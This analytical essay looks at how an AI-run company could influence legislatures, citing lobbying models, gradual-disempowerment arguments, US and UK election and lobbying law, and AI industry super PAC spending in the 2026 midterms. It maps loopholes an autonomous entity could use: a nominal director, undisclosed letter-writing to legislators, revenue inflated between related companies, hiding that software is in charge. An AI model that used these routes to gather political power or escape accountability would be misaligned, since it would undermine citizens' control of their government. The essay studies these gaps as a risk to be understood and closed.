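Hall and Deardorff had reason to doubt that contributions buy votes. In a careful study they cite, by Thomas Stratmann, farm groups appeared to have bought votes for an extra $180 each on the 1985 farm bill and $130 each on the 1990 bill. Hall and Deardorff remarked that at those prices legislators were practically giving their votes away. Think tanks that had no campaign money to give also got plenty of access to legislators, which is hard to explain if access is for sale.

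Their own model begins with a legislator who cares about several issues and has limited time and staff. To influence a bill, she has to draft amendments, negotiate, and persuade colleagues. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can supply research, speeches, head counts and tactical advice. If he writes a speech she was going to give anyway, her staff can spend the time saved on other issues. Usually, though, she has to contribute something as well. If she likes the lobbyist's idea for an amendment, she may tell an assistant to drop other work and develop it with him, which advances his issue but delays another.

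Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, particularly committee chairs and party leaders, whose work has the greatest effect. Lobbyists will rarely approach opponents, who would use any help against the lobbyists' cause. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change votes, but expect this only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote will probably settle the matter, and the result is in doubt. In their account, contributions can still signal a shared cause or help a lobbyist get his call returned.

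This model involves no bargain that would need enforcing, so it would suit an entity that legislators had no reason to trust. It also makes capture harder to detect, because the legislator sincerely agrees with the lobbyist and is grateful for the help. Hall and Deardorff conclude that lobbying can harm representation without compromising any individual representative, since legislators end up working hardest for the groups that can afford to help them. They also assume that legislators know what lobbyists want and that a lobbyist who lies will lose access. An entity that worked through several newly created groups could weaken that safeguard.

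### When lobbying labour becomes cheap

Lower labour costs affect the legislative subsidy most directly. In another invented example, an entity spends 1 on research for a friendly legislator. A day of work costs 0.1, so this buys ten days. If AI cuts the price to 0.01, it buys a hundred. But the legislator's staff need one day to check and use every ten days of help, and they have only four days to spare. They can use forty days of help, so the useful subsidy rises fourfold instead of tenfold, and the entity needs to spend only 0.4 to provide it. Staff time is then the limit, and more help brings no benefit unless the legislator moves staff from another issue.

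Cheaper labour does not change the price of 5 in the auction model, which depends on how much the government values the bill, but it can bring in a new bidder. Suppose the bill is worth 2 to the rival firm and organising a campaign costs it 1.5. It would also have to pay the government just over 1, for a total of just over 2.5, so it stays out. If its organising costs fall to 0.15, it enters and the bill passes. The lower costs help the entity's opponent, because the entity could afford to lobby before costs fell.

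Olson's argument supports the same conclusion. A citizen would not pay 0.5 for a campaign that brings him 0.01, but he might run it alone if it cost only 0.005.

| Model | Assumption that carries the conclusion | Effect of cheaper lobbying labour |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Individuals gain too little to pay for a campaign | Weakens the conclusion, if costs fall below one person's gain |
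| Contributions to a government | Politicians trade public welfare for money at a fixed rate | No change in the price; a rival may enter |
| Buying votes in turn | The losing side gets the last move | No change in payments; faster reactions may help one side |
| Paying for decisive votes | The buyer can identify these votes and make credible promises | Little change in payments; easier to plan and communicate |
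| Legislative subsidy | Legislators lack time and staff, and lobbyists help allies | More help, up to the limit of the office's attention |

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, gave an early account of automated lobbying in *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, a New York Times essay of January 2023. They expected AI to produce large numbers of letters and comments on regulations. They worried more about systems that could work out which legislators have influence over a bill and how to approach each one. In a later essay they discussed how an AI system could search for and draft "microlegislation", small changes to a bill that benefit a narrow interest.

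Some of these methods would last longer than others. Letters from constituents influence a legislator because they take effort and so show that people care. In Hall and Deardorff's model, letter campaigns make allies work harder and opponents hold back, and they can change the votes of those in the middle. If anyone can produce ten thousand letters for a few dollars, legislators have reason to ignore all letters, including genuine ones. Targeting is more durable because it saves attention instead of competing for it. Microlegislation is also more durable, because opponents have to find the important clause among hundreds before they can object. They can use AI to look for it, but they also need an ally with time to get it removed.

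### Why is there so little money?

If contributions bought policy at a good rate, firms should spend far more on them than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million and government decisions affected hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) made a similar comparison for the 2000 election. Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent about $2 trillion. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, and the firms received contracts worth about $134 billion.

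Using Stratmann's estimates, Ansolabehere and colleagues calculated that $192,000 of contributions in 1985 had saved a sugar programme worth more than $5 billion to producers over five years, which would be a return of about 26,000 to one. If such returns were available, companies should have been eager to contribute. Yet 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, the type of fund through which firms and unions could give to candidates. Legal limits did not hold them back, because only 4 per cent of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the maximum.

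Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most giving is a form of political participation, which people pay for because they enjoy it or believe in it. Individuals gave nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, averaging about $115 each. Only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. After accounting for lasting differences among legislators and among their constituents, the researchers found little relationship between money and votes.

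The models offer other explanations. Politicians with a high value of *a* would make only small concessions for money, so firms would have little to buy. Dal Bó's buyer might get a great deal while paying very little. Hall and Deardorff would expect to find the money in lobbying, since interest groups spent more on lobbying Congress than on contributions and independent campaign spending combined. Ansolabehere (2013), in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*, added that returns depend on who has to compete. If many politicians compete for one firm's support, a tiny contribution can achieve a great deal. At the opposite extreme, politicians can collect enormous sums and do nothing in return.

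Ansolabehere and colleagues found models with only one buyer unrealistic, because high returns should attract other buyers. This objection is good for sugar, where anyone could read about the profits, but weaker for threats and promises that leave no record, because competitors can't copy a method they don't know about.

An AI-run entity that served only its own financial interest would get no pleasure from taking part in politics, so it would give only if it expected a return. It should give less than human donors if contributions buy little, but if human firms have overlooked profitable opportunities, it might find them by comparing thousands of bills and legislators. Small contributions in the past are therefore weak evidence about how such an entity would behave, particularly since the figures predate super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections without giving to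 candidates.

### A state that depends less on people

All these models assume that politicians have some reason to care about the public. According to Goldberg and Maggi, Grossman and Helpman later showed that the government's aims in their model can arise from two parties competing for seats while lobbies pay to influence the election. On this account, politicians value public welfare because voters can remove them.

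Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over government through ordinary competition, without a sudden takeover, hostile AI or a single transformative advance in capabilities. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems did most of the work and companies using them paid most of the taxes, a government would have less need to serve its citizens and more reason to please the businesses that supplied its revenue.

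In the auction model, this would appear as a fall in *a*. The entity in the illustration can't block the bill when *a* is 49, but it can when *a* is 0.5. If the American estimate is anywhere near right, *a* would have to fall more than eightyfold before the entity could block the bill. But the entity's stake could grow at the same time. An entity that would lose 600 from a bill worth 10 to the public could block it at any *a* below 60.

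Voting is the main weakness in the argument. A citizen who no longer works or pays tax, such as a retired person, can still vote, and parties that compete for his vote have a reason to look after him. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain how elections would stop constraining governments. Rulers who no longer fear strikes or mutinies might ignore the results, or large-scale persuasion might lead voters to support whatever the entities wanted.

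British rule in India gives some support to both sides. The people of Bengal paid the taxes that sustained the Company, but this gave them no say in Parliament, so being useful to a government is evidently not enough to gain influence over it. However, Parliament ended Company rule after a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers, whose service the Company could not do without. The soldiers' usefulness mattered when they withdrew their service, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose this power.

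*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could replace most workers, governments would still need people's labour and taxes. Even then, an AI-run entity could try to block a bill, because none of the lobbying models depends on workers becoming unnecessary.

### Rivals and time

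AI-run entities might hold each other in check, as the rival firm did in the illustration. In the auction model, as Goldberg and Maggi explain, if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the lobbies' combined interests are the same as the public's, and the government chooses free trade. Competition fully protects the public in this case only because every citizen belongs to a lobby. People who own no part of any AI-run entity would be left out. Competition can also hurt the lobbies. Dixit and colleagues found that when lobbies compete for direct payments from the government, under some further assumptions, the government takes the whole gain and the lobbies would all have been better off agreeing not to lobby.

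Whether rival entities check each other's influence also depends on the bill. Two entities that compete for customers may fight over a subsidy and still agree that the state should not take back powers they both hold. The outport merchants were a similarly limited check on the Company, since they wanted its trade but had much less reason to want to govern India. Entities with a common interest would still face Olson's problem, because each would prefer the others to pay for the campaign. Copies of the same AI system might find it easier to co-operate, but this is conjecture.

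In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new methods take a long time to change society because businesses have to reorganise around them and laws have to adapt. They expect AI to have large economic effects over decades, while people keep control of important decisions. If they are right, AI-run entities would gather power slowly, and a state could respond before the entities became too strong.

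The argument is more convincing for the entities than for lobbying. An AI-run entity needs banks, customers and courts to deal with it, and they can be cautious. A lobbyist can start using a new drafting tool the day it appears, while a legislature may take years to change its procedures. Parliament also had plenty of time to deal with the Company, since nineteen years passed between the grant of the *diwani* in 1765 and the creation of the Board of Control. In the auction model, such a delay helps the entity if the value of its powers to the entity grows faster than the value to the public of taking them back. The most the entity would pay to block the bill then rises faster than the price of blocking it.

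## What the law lets an AI-run entity do in politics

The law forbids some kinds of political spending, caps others and requires others to be disclosed. The models of lobbying leave out these rules. An AI-run entity also raises the prior question of whether a company can lawfully exist when software makes all its decisions.

### Software in charge of a company

An AI system cannot hold a bank account or sue for a debt in its own name, so it needs a company to do these things. In Delaware, which charters most large American companies, every director of a corporation must be a human being, and the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. These rules are settled but easy to satisfy, because a director who signs whatever the system proposes is still a director. Under English law, a director who never uses independent judgement breaches a duty, but he owes that duty to the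 company, and if he also holds the shares, there may be nobody with a reason to sue him.

The American limited liability company (LLC) may not need even that one person. Bayern (2016) argues in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that software can already use an LLC to exercise many of a legal person's rights. A founder forms the company and becomes its only member, the LLC's equivalent of a shareholder. She signs an operating agreement that commits the company to act on a particular program's output, transfers the program to the company, and resigns. The company continues to own property and make contracts, because an enforceable agreement can refer to anything observable, including the state of a computer.

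The resignation is the weak point because, under the uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after ninety days without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override, and he defended his reading of the statutes in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann replies from the standpoint of Swiss law and describes Bayern's claim as one of de facto personhood in certain US states. No court appears to have tested Bayern's argument.

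Bayern (2019) suggested on the University of Oxford's law blog that it hardly matters whether a company has members. A founder could stay on as a member but sign a contract never to change the operating agreement. A company could also have thousands of members who may act only unanimously, so that in practice they would never act. He added that courts apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal arrangements, so a company formed in one permissive state could probably operate in the others.

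In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) took up Bayern's argument and drew a darker conclusion. He expected companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime, where their advantage over human-run companies would be greatest, and to use their legal identity to hide the fact that software runs them. In the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, LoPucki claimed a consensus among scholars that anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation. This overstated the agreement, since Bayern was still answering doubters a year later. Concealment has become no harder in the United States, where the Treasury in March 2025 exempted American-formed companies from a new duty to report their owners. Britain began compulsory identity checks on directors that November, but a director who makes no decisions can still pass them.

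The dispute over memberless companies matters less for political purposes than it seems, because a nominal director gives the software the same practical control without relying on a contested reading of the statutes.

### What the personhood bans cover

A 2022 Idaho law forbids granting personhood to AI, animals and "environmental elements" (reprinted in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*). North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee is probably the fourth state with such a law. Its legislature sent a bill to the governor on 15 April 2026, after votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review still called the bill pending in June, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, which appeared around July, counts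 it among four that have passed. A Tennessee bill can become law without the governor's signature if the governor doesn't veto it. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a ban in March, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* does not include Oklahoma in its count.

Under these laws, software cannot be a legal person, but an AI-run company is itself the legal person and owns or rents the software. An Idaho court could conceivably treat a memberless LLC as a form of AI personhood, especially since the statute expressly protects only companies that the state recognised before July 2022. The text does not require that result, though, and it would not affect a company with a human director. An Ohio bill comes closer to addressing the problem because it would also deny AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*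 (2026).

### Election money in the United States

Federal law has barred corporations from giving to candidates for Congress or the presidency since 1907, and the ban also covers gifts to national parties. A corporation may run a political action committee, but it can ask only its shareholders, managers and their families to fund it, and an AI-run company has hardly any such people.

In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place but struck down the ban on corporations' independent spending, meaning spending that no candidate has helped to plan. Two months later, in SpeechNow.org v. FEC, a federal appeals court removed the limits on individuals' gifts to groups that only spend independently. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) then confirmed that corporations could give to these groups too, which completed the legal basis for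 super PACs. Outside groups spent more than $4 billion on the 2024 federal elections, almost twelve times as much as in 2008, according to OpenSecrets figures cited in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics* (2026). AI developers under human control already use super PACs.

Nobody has decided whether a company run by software has the same right. The Court held that the government may not restrict independent spending just because the speaker is a corporation, partly because voters have an interest in hearing what is said. By that reasoning, it makes no difference who wrote the advertisement. But the Court also described corporations as associations of citizens, and an LLC with no members is not an association of citizens. It would be much harder to deny the right to a company with one human shareholder.

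Foreigners may not contribute or spend in any American election, federal, state or local, and FEC rules forbid them to take part in a company's decisions about such spending. A program has no nationality, so an American company does not break this ban just because foreigners wrote its software. A foreigner who told the AI running the company to support a party would break it. The rules are much less clear if a foreign engineer told the AI only to make profits and it then spent money on an election to increase them.

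Federal law also forbids making political contributions in another person's name, including contributions to super PACs. An AI system would break this rule if it passed money through its director's bank account or through shell companies set up to hide the source, but a subsidiary could give its own trading profits without breaking this rule.

### Lobbying with no lobbyist

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that lobbies for itself must register once it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, the threshold since January 2025. The Act defines a lobbyist as an "individual" who makes more than one contact with officials for a paying client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying.

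Software is probably not an "individual" under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the word ordinarily means a human being, and a federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2022 when it ruled that an AI system could not be an inventor under patent law. If the same reading applies here, a company whose AI system wrote to all 535 members of Congress would have no lobbyist and so nothing to register, however much it spent. This is an inference from the Act's definitions, and no court has ruled on it. The government could argue that the person who set up the system made the contacts, just as a person who sends letters by computer does. That argument is good if someone chose to lobby, but weak if the owner only asked for profits and the system contacted Congress without being told to.

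If the company hires a lobbying firm, the firm has to register, name the company as its client and report its fees and the issues involved. The form has no question about whether a human runs the client. The Act also doesn't cover campaigns that persuade constituents to write to their representatives. An AI-run company could therefore provide the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described without appearing in the register.

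### The British rules and the bill before Parliament

British law does almost the opposite, letting a company give any amount to a political party but limiting what parties and campaigners can spend. Under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, a party may accept a gift from any company that is registered and incorporated in the UK and carries on business there. The last condition is weak. *Tougher rules on political interference to keep UK elections secure*, from MHCLG, the housing and local government ministry responsible for election law, describes a system in which a company registered today, owned by anyone and funded from anywhere, can donate without having traded.

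Company law also requires shareholders to approve political donations above £5,000 in a year, and directors who give without approval must repay the money. This rule protects shareholders from directors, so it does not prevent such donations when one compliant person is the sole shareholder and director.

The UK government's *Political finance* (2026) lists three tests for company donors in the Representation of the People Bill, which ministers introduced in February 2026. A company would need to have earned enough revenue to cover the gift, have its headquarters in the UK, and be majority owned or controlled by UK electors or by UK citizens who usually live there. A party would also have to assess the risk of foreign or illicit money behind any donation over £11,180. The bill is not yet law. Kambo's *Loose ends* (2026) reports that on 26 November it was in committee in the House of Lords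 and the government had tabled almost 300 amendments.

Ministers designed these tests to stop foreign money, and an AI-run company with a British shareholder could pass all of them. The ownership test depends on who holds the shares or the votes, and a person who always votes as the system suggests still holds them. Critics have found similar gaps for human donors. Transparency International UK warned that a rich person could buy a company that qualifies. Westminster Brief's *Donations to Political Parties* records a question in the Lords about whether a foreign owner might divide a company among relatives to keep each below the control threshold.

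The revenue test is the easiest to pass. MHCLG's *Tougher measures on political finance through the Representation of the People Bill* (2026) explains that the revenue may come from the previous three years. Vijay Rangarajan, who heads the Electoral Commission, told members of Parliament that profit would be a better measure, in evidence published on Parallel Parliament (2026). MHCLG (2026) defends revenue because a growing business may have low profits while it is investing. Rangarajan's argument is stronger for AI-run companies. Two companies run by the same AI system could bill each other £10 million for services, and each would then have enough revenue to support a £10 million donation, even if neither had made a profit.

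A separate clause would stop parties from keeping donations made in cryptoassets, a form of payment that suits software well. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) prints the provision, which would treat any such donation as coming from an impermissible donor.

Lobbying is less regulated in the UK than in Washington. The UK's register, created by a 2014 Act, covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients. A company that lobbies for itself does not have to register, whether it uses people or software, and nobody has to register contact with ordinary MPs. An MP who accepts a gift worth £300 or more must declare it, according to the UK government's *Flowchart of Donations Rules*, so free research might become public if someone assigned it a value.

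### Ten million to spend

Suppose an AI system runs a Delaware corporation with $10 million to spend on politics. Its only director is an American citizen who also owns the shares and approves whatever the system proposes. An English company with £10 million is run the same way, except that its director is British. The table shows the legal position of each company in November 2026, before the British bill takes effect.

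| Use of the money | Is it legal? | What becomes public | Who is liable for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: give to a federal candidate or party | No, in any amount | Nothing lawful to report | The company, a director who consents, and a recipient who knowingly accepts |
| US: repay the director for her own gifts | No | Her name, as if she were the donor | The company and the director |
| US: give $10 million to a super PAC | Yes, unless the company has a federal contract | The company's name and address, the date and the amount | The committee and its treasurer for false reports; the company if the money is really someone else's |
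| US: buy election advertisements | Yes, if no candidate helps to plan them | The payer, the cost and the candidate, within 48 hours for large sums | The company |
| US: have the system write to Congress | Yes | Probably nothing | Probably nobody |
| UK: give £10 million to a party | Yes, if the shareholder approves | The company's name and the amount | The party and its treasurer for accepting a forbidden gift; the director if there was no approval |
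| UK: campaign under the company's own name | Yes, up to a limit | Registration, and a return of spending | The company and the person it names as responsible |
| UK: have the system write to MPs | Yes | Nothing from the company | Nobody |

In the American case, the system can spend all the company's money on elections, as long as it does so independently of the candidates. If elections became the company's main purpose, it would also have to register as a political committee and appoint a treasurer. The limit for outside campaigners in the year before a British general election is below £1 million nationwide, so the British company could not spend all its money on its own campaign and would do better to give to a party. In 2024, a party that contested every seat in Great Britain could spend about £34 million on its national campaign, so a £10 million gift could have paid for nearly a third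 of it.

In each case where the donation is legal, the public would see a company's name, and the director's name in the company's filings. Neither country requires the donor to reveal that an AI system chose the recipient.

It is unclear whether anyone is liable when the system breaks a rule that its director does not understand. The FEC can seek a civil penalty without proving intent, but American prosecutors have to show that somebody acted knowingly and wilfully. Courts attribute to a company what its human agents knew, and under a leading statement of American agency law, a computer program is a tool of its user and cannot be an agent. If the system disguised a donation and the director signed without reading, there might be nobody whose knowledge would count. British prosecutors would face the same difficulty, because helping a forbidden donor is a crime only if done knowingly. British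 law also applies some directors' duties to a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. The system would fit that definition if it were a person, and someone who secretly steered it could qualify.

The system's logs would then be the best evidence, and the company that makes or hosts the model might hold them. An official review of foreign money in British politics recommended letting the Electoral Commission demand information from anyone who may hold relevant material, according to the House of Lords Library (2026). This power would matter more for AI-run donors than for ordinary ones, because the logs might be the only record of their planning.

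### Refusing companies the power to spend

Hawaii and Montana have tried to stop corporate election spending without having to find out who controls each company. Their legislation is based on the theory that a corporation has only the powers a state grants it, so a state may withhold the power to spend on elections. KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics* (2026) traces the theory to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, which argued that a right to spend has no meaning for an entity without the power to do so. Montana's draft would revoke all the powers the state has given corporations and grant back only those they need for business (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

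Hawaii acted first, with Act 11, which its governor signed on 14 May 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 unless a court blocks it. It covers LLCs, partnerships and non-profit corporations as well as ordinary companies, including those from other states that do business in Hawaii. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued in September. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026) reports that one federal judge has both cases and that by 13 November she had not ruled on either request to suspend the law. The state attorney general's office had opposed the measure in the legislature, partly because it would be hard to defend in court. The governor has since nominated a new attorney general, and *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?* (Fukumoto, 2026) urges senators to ask him where he stands on the law.

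Montana's voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, on 3 November with about 65 per cent of the vote (Thomas 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). Business groups had tried to stop it in April, but the state's Supreme Court declined to review an initiative before the vote (Drew 2026, *Montana Supreme Court dismisses constitutionality challenge to ‘The Montana Plan’ initiative*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is an ordinary statute that the legislature can amend or repeal (KBZK, *Sponsors say proposed political spending initiative on track to make ballot*), so the rule against buying influence over legislators will last only as long as they choose to keep it.

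The constitutional objection is serious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) calls Act 11 a ban on political speech that the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected. Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*, a law firm's note, argues that Initiative 194 conflicts with Citizens United on spending in candidate elections and with First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti (1978) on spending on ballot questions. Citizens United also rejected the argument that a state may require corporations to give up political speech in exchange for advantages such as limited liability. Supporters answer that defining a corporation's powers is different from restricting its rights. A lower court would have to accept that distinction to uphold either law, and the Supreme Court relied on Citizens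 United to strike down an earlier Montana ban in 2012.

If the laws survive, they would bind AI-run companies as a side effect, because they apply to every artificial person. According to Holtzman Vogel, a company that breaks Montana's rule forfeits its corporate privileges there, including limited liability, which would expose its owners to its debts. That penalty might not work so well against Bayern's memberless company, which has no owners. The laws also apply only to money spent on elections and ballot measures, so the system could still send its research and proposed amendments to every legislator in both states.

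## Campaign money and lobbying by AI companies in 2025 and 2026

American AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on elections and lobbying in 2025 and 2026, when the lawmakers they wanted to influence were deciding how far the state should control AI. None of these companies is an AI-run entity, since people decided how much to give and whom to support, but they are the nearest case observed.

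### Two networks and the model they copied

The donors formed two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It supports light federal rules that would override state laws on AI. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stricter rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Its main corporate backer is Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

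Each network has a separate committee for each party. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First does the same through Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats, and Defending Our Values, for Republicans. A voter who saw one of these names on an advertisement would have no reason to think of AI.

Leading the Future reported raising $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), and $50 million of that came from four people: Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. With so few donors, Olson's problem of persuading a large group to pay for a campaign hardly arises.

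Both networks also include a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future's is Build American AI, and Public First's is Public First Action. NOTUS explains that such a group can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to report its total fundraising to the tax authorities once a year.

A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action in February is publicly known because the company announced it. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, puts Anthropic's total gifts to groups tied to Public First at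 about $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited spending its money on elections. That condition may restrict less than it appears to, because a gift for other purposes frees the rest of a nonprofit's money for elections.

The model for both networks was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. According to Sledge, Fairshake built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured strict regulation, and helped friendly candidates in both parties. Crypto committees spent about $133 million on the 2024 elections, including $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Fortune (2024) noted that their advertisements in the most important races avoided mentioning crypto. This approach can work even if voters disagree with the industry about regulation, as long as politicians know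 who paid for the advertisements and why.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, according to NDTV Profit. Two of the 48 races, including a Senate contest in Mississippi, were still undecided at the time. Public First put its spending at more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

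The money totals depend on what each source includes. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, tracks spending by crypto and AI groups. By election day, White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) had counted $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races, well below the two networks' combined $117 million. The higher figures probably include state elections and some of the nonprofits' work. Public First spent more than its opponent by both Ynet's and NDTV Profit's figures, so the common complaint that all the money opposes regulation is wrong about these elections.

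Neither Leading the Future's win rate of 85 per cent nor Public First's 59 per cent measures what the money achieved. If a group gives to forty candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning, on average 38 of them will win even if the money doesn't change a single vote.

White separates safe races from competitive ones. She counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a forecasting newsletter, rates it "Toss-up" or "Lean", and a primary as competitive if the polls are close. Crypto and AI groups spent money in 171 contests. The 44 competitive contests received 72 per cent of the money, while the 105 safe ones received 18 per cent.

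Fairshake's spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reported the morning after the general election that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the crypto industry spent $64 million of the $74.7 million trying to stop Brown from returning to the Senate. On White's race-by-race list, AI groups spent only about $6 million to $7 million on the losing side.

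AI groups lost little in competitive general elections because they mostly avoided them. According to Sledge, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's 41 victories therefore show mainly that it was good at picking likely winners. Supporting them could still be worth the money, because a member who would have won anyway may remember who helped. White thinks the aim in such races is to buy or reward loyalty.

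Campaign spending does not guarantee a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. Donalds then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan that Democrats almost always win. Leading the Future made him one of its first targets. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes an early advertisement which argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

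Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Another super PAC, funded by the crypto investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million for him. The spending by these two supporters roughly accounts for the $19 million that Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives for all the groups that supported him.

Bores came second in the primary on 23 June. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39 per cent of the vote. He had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. On election night he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

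Leading the Future's money may have kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of the law it had attacked him for. Public First's side spent more than twice as much and lost, so the result is poor evidence that money decides elections.

Some of Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. He thinks the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). But Calvin is not neutral, and Bores's supporters also spent $19 million on favourable publicity, which could explain his rise equally well.

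### Darline Graham in South Carolina

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Darline Graham, a Republican whom President Trump had chosen for the race, was defending a seat in a state he had won by 18 points in 2024. On 16 September, Leading the Future announced $2 million of advertising for Republican Senate candidates in several states, including Graham, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In the final weeks, as the seat looked increasingly unsafe, Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, also spent money on her.

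Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the total at $4.8 million through two committees, while White and NDTV Profit put it at about $4.1 million. Late filings may explain the difference. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". Andrews won, and Graham received 46.5 per cent of the vote.

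Graham lost despite about $4 million in support. Carson said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", but it does not show that the money hurt her, because much of it came when she was already in trouble. A group that tries to rescue failing candidates will back many losers, even if its advertisements win votes.

Republicans were also losing for other reasons. The president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republicans also lost Senate races in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $171,000 and $81,000 respectively.

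### What voters told the pollsters

In an NBC News exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in the same poll considered data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent considered them a "major" factor. Three-quarters would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one.

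These answers are weak evidence of what voters think about the laws the two networks were fighting over. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their community. Asked to explain their views, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment and 13 per cent a general distrust of AI. Someone who worries about the local water supply may have no opinion on whether AI companies should report safety incidents. Rogelberg also cites research from before the New York primary in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters.

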